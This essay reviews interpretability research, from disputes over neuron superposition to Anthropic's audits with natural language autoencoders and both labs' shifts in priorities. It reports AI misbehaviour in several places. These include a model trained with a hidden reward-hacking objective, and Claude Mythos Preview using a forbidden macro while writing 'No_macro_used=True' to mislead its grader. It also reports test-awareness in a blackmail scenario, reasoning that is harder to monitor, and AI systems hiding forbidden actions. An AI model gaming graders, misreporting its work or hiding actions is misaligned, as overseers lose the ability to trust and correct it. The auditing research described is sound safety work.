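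"Zoom In" illustrated superposition with a circuit in InceptionV1 that spreads a car signal over dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it to mean that the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published another. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on his essay, he also thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects only a V shape that they share.

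InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest to interpret, with almost no neurons that people could easily understand. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is a much stronger argument than rereading one circuit, because a shortage of neurons should have made the layer equally hard to interpret in both versions.

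His figures for language models come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

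Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, and those offshoots grow more offshoots. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Under superposition, features would instead share a neuron because they seldom interfere with each other, whatever they mean.

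He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its weak point is the word "related". If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related, a determined reader could find a link between almost any two things. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better safeguard against this than inspecting it afterwards. Cammarata has watched some neurons this way, and says the pattern has held wherever he looked.

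### How other researchers responded

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, studied another Qwen model. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in most of the model's neurons, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron did. Using only the description, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

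Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one of the Gospels. The pairing makes sense given the neuron's effect on the output, since it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

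Critics mostly objected that people were reading too much into the essay. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because researchers could know what each neuron detects and still know very little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Olah does not appear to have replied in public.

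Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's findings count mainly against the 2023 work, which took apart a layer of neurons. Researchers would still need a tool for separating overlapping features in the residual stream, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found.

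### What this means for the 2019 curve

Olah's 2019 graph showed a dip in interpretability for middling networks, which he attributed to a lack of capacity. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size and found all of them broadly understandable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This suggests the dip came at least partly from poor network design.

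The evidence on larger models is more mixed. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, which fits Olah's hope that capable models would stay readable. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron might be as clear in the largest model as in the smallest, but an explanation of a single token would have about twenty times as many parts.

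Cammarata's audits provide little evidence about the final drop, where Olah expected models to use concepts that no human has. An auditor who found such a concept would probably count it among the 2 to 4 per cent of poles not yet understood, or name it after the nearest familiar thing.

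## Has interpretability made AI safer, and what does Olah say of it now?

Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability, and Anthropic has since tried it on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues described a harder version of the auditing game that the Clarity team had played with image classifiers. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about its training then looked for worrying behaviour and tried to explain it.

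The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of the flaws. The model also exploited the others, which it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim that extended beyond the behaviors they had rewarded.

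Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the training data contained the documents about the flaws. Anthropic explained in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of a later tool, that interpretability had helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to that data. In a real model, the responsible data might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

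### Turning activations into sentences

The later tool was meant to work without that help. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that a researcher still has to interpret, whereas a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool was built from two extra copies of the model under study.

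The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations h from one layer at one token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original list. If its attempt is h′, training minimises

loss = average squared distance between h and h′

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a close reconstruction. The researchers measured success as

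share explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the share explained is 0.7. For the trained autoencoders, this share was between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the description to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code but doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

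### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool in its safety checks before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" came up in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and later found such examples. This is a success for auditing because the descriptions led the researchers to a fault that people could confirm without trusting the tool.

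Another case shows how easily an auditor could go wrong. The researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. An attribution graph suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied mostly on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

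They also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how Claude would act in a real situation.

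To measure how common this was, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reported signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion there. The figure was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

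Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell when they made scenarios more realistic, and it responded as predicted when they altered the model's activations to change its awareness of tests. These checks show that the tool can detect such awareness, but the exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the verbaliser is itself a language model. It might find signs of a contrived situation in the activations and infer a test that the original model had not inferred.

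The descriptions contain inventions, including quotations of phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained about equally common throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. An auditor can check a quotation against the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring.

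Anthropic then returned to the model with the hidden objective, this time giving an AI auditor no access to the training data. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without them, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about three times in four, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten answers was right.

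### Two findings from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's tool came closest to catching deliberate deception in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, though it didn't write any such reasoning down. Anyone who read the code carefully could have caught the cheating, but the tool supplied evidence of the motive, which an auditor needs to tell a trick from a careless mistake.

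When researchers suppressed features associated with security risks in Mythos Preview, the model behaved more aggressively, according to its system card, the report on its capabilities and safety tests. This is probably because those features helped the model to recognise danger and hold back. The finding supports Charbel-Raphaël's point that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A developer who switched off every alarming feature could make a model less safe.

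### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues published negative results from testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They had hoped that detectors built on an autoencoder's features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompts, but a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, did better. The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

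That test did not suit the method especially well, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An auditor often doesn't, and a list of features can suggest possibilities that nobody would have thought to build a probe for. But the test was a fair way to check whether features were better building blocks than raw activations, and for this purpose they were not.

Two months later, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda, the team's leader, argued more broadly that no current approach was likely to give high confidence that a model was not deceptive. Finding evidence of deception is easier than proving its absence, because researchers can't be sure that their tools have captured everything that matters. He still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, alongside tests of what models do.

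In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chose problems that mattered for making AGI safe and measured progress on "proxy tasks", smaller problems that researchers can test on today's models. They tried prompting, probes and other simple methods first, and designed something more complex only when these failed. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model as an example. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods in that work.

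Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought a mechanistic account would be most useful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a scheming model and an honest one both pass a test. He also argued that researchers could tell whether they were making progress. They can replace activations with values predicted from an explanation, as Goodfire later did, or test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

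Gao's measures address the criticism that full understanding is too vague a goal, but not Vaintrob's worry that AGI might arrive before that goal is reached. That worry accounts for much of the disagreement between the two camps. If AGI is only a few years away, a crude probe that works now may be more useful than a complete theory that comes too late. But the theory may be the only thing that helps if today's methods stop working on more capable models.

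Goodfire's findings about neurons gave the ambitious side some encouragement in late 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalled that the field had set out to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate problems in future models. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may not hold for the unusual prompts that cause problems.

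### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had been more optimistic than DeepMind. In 2025 its chief executive, Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful. But on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had also changed direction. Over the previous year, its main focus had moved from the long-term effort to reverse-engineer neural networks completely towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

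One reason was that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only the text will miss more of it, so Lindsey's team wants to improve and use methods that inspect activations directly.

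Recent incidents have also created more work for the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, so that developers can prevent some of these problems.

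These reasons concern urgency and don't show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey wrote the update for the team, so it is evidence of what the team now does, not of whether Olah has changed his mind. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, as in its older agenda, though often at a higher level than individual circuits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) included early work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers amplify them.

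A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, shows how the emphasis has moved. Investigators can use it to see which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers without first tracing the circuits that produced them. It works by estimating how small changes in the activations would affect later ones. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

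### Olah at the Vatican

Olah made his most prominent recent statement on 25 May 2026, at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic published it as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*. He began by warning that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing". He mentioned commercial and geopolitical pressure, the race to stay at the research frontier, and the researchers' own pride and ambition. He said good intentions would not free researchers from these influences, so the world needed informed critics who were not subject to them.

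Olah also said that AI systems are grown rather than engineered like a bridge or an airplane, which people understand because they designed every part. In 2019 he had hoped interpretability would help turn machine learning into something more like structural engineering, but his description in 2026 implies that this has not yet happened. He spoke about how strange his team's discoveries were and did not present the work as a way to guarantee safety.

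Olah said the team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not know what this meant, but thought it deserved continued attention. Anthropic had published experiments on both introspection and these internal states.

Anthropic published Lindsey's work on introspection in October 2025 as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey found the direction that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. In the best-known example, Claude said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. This suggests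 Claude's answer depended on its internal state and was not just a guess from the text. But even Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective setting.

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt particular emotions, then used its activations on these stories to find a direction for each emotion. In a version of the blackmail scenario, strengthening the direction for desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail the engineer, and strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. The directions therefore affect behaviour, which is what "functionally" means here. The researchers did not claim that Claude feels anything. A model that has learned to write convincing characters would need to represent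 desperation whether or not it had feelings.

Olah was careful to say that he did not know what the findings meant. Still, "evidence of introspection" is a generous summary of an ability that fails four times out of five, and few people in that audience would have known the figure. His list of emotions may also lead listeners to imagine an inner life. The steering experiment shows that researchers can find a pattern associated with an emotion and use it to change what Claude does, but it can't establish that Claude has an inner life.

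Anthropic's presence at the event is open to criticism too. The company competes at the frontier, and it gains credibility when a founder appears beside the Pope and speaks frankly about the industry's faults. Olah named the incentives, but he announced no commitment that would limit their effect on Anthropic. He asked for informed critics without offering them access to Claude's weights or activations. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't use these to check its results on Claude. Most of the critics he invited can only send Claude prompts and read its replies, like the team that failed the 2025 auditing game.
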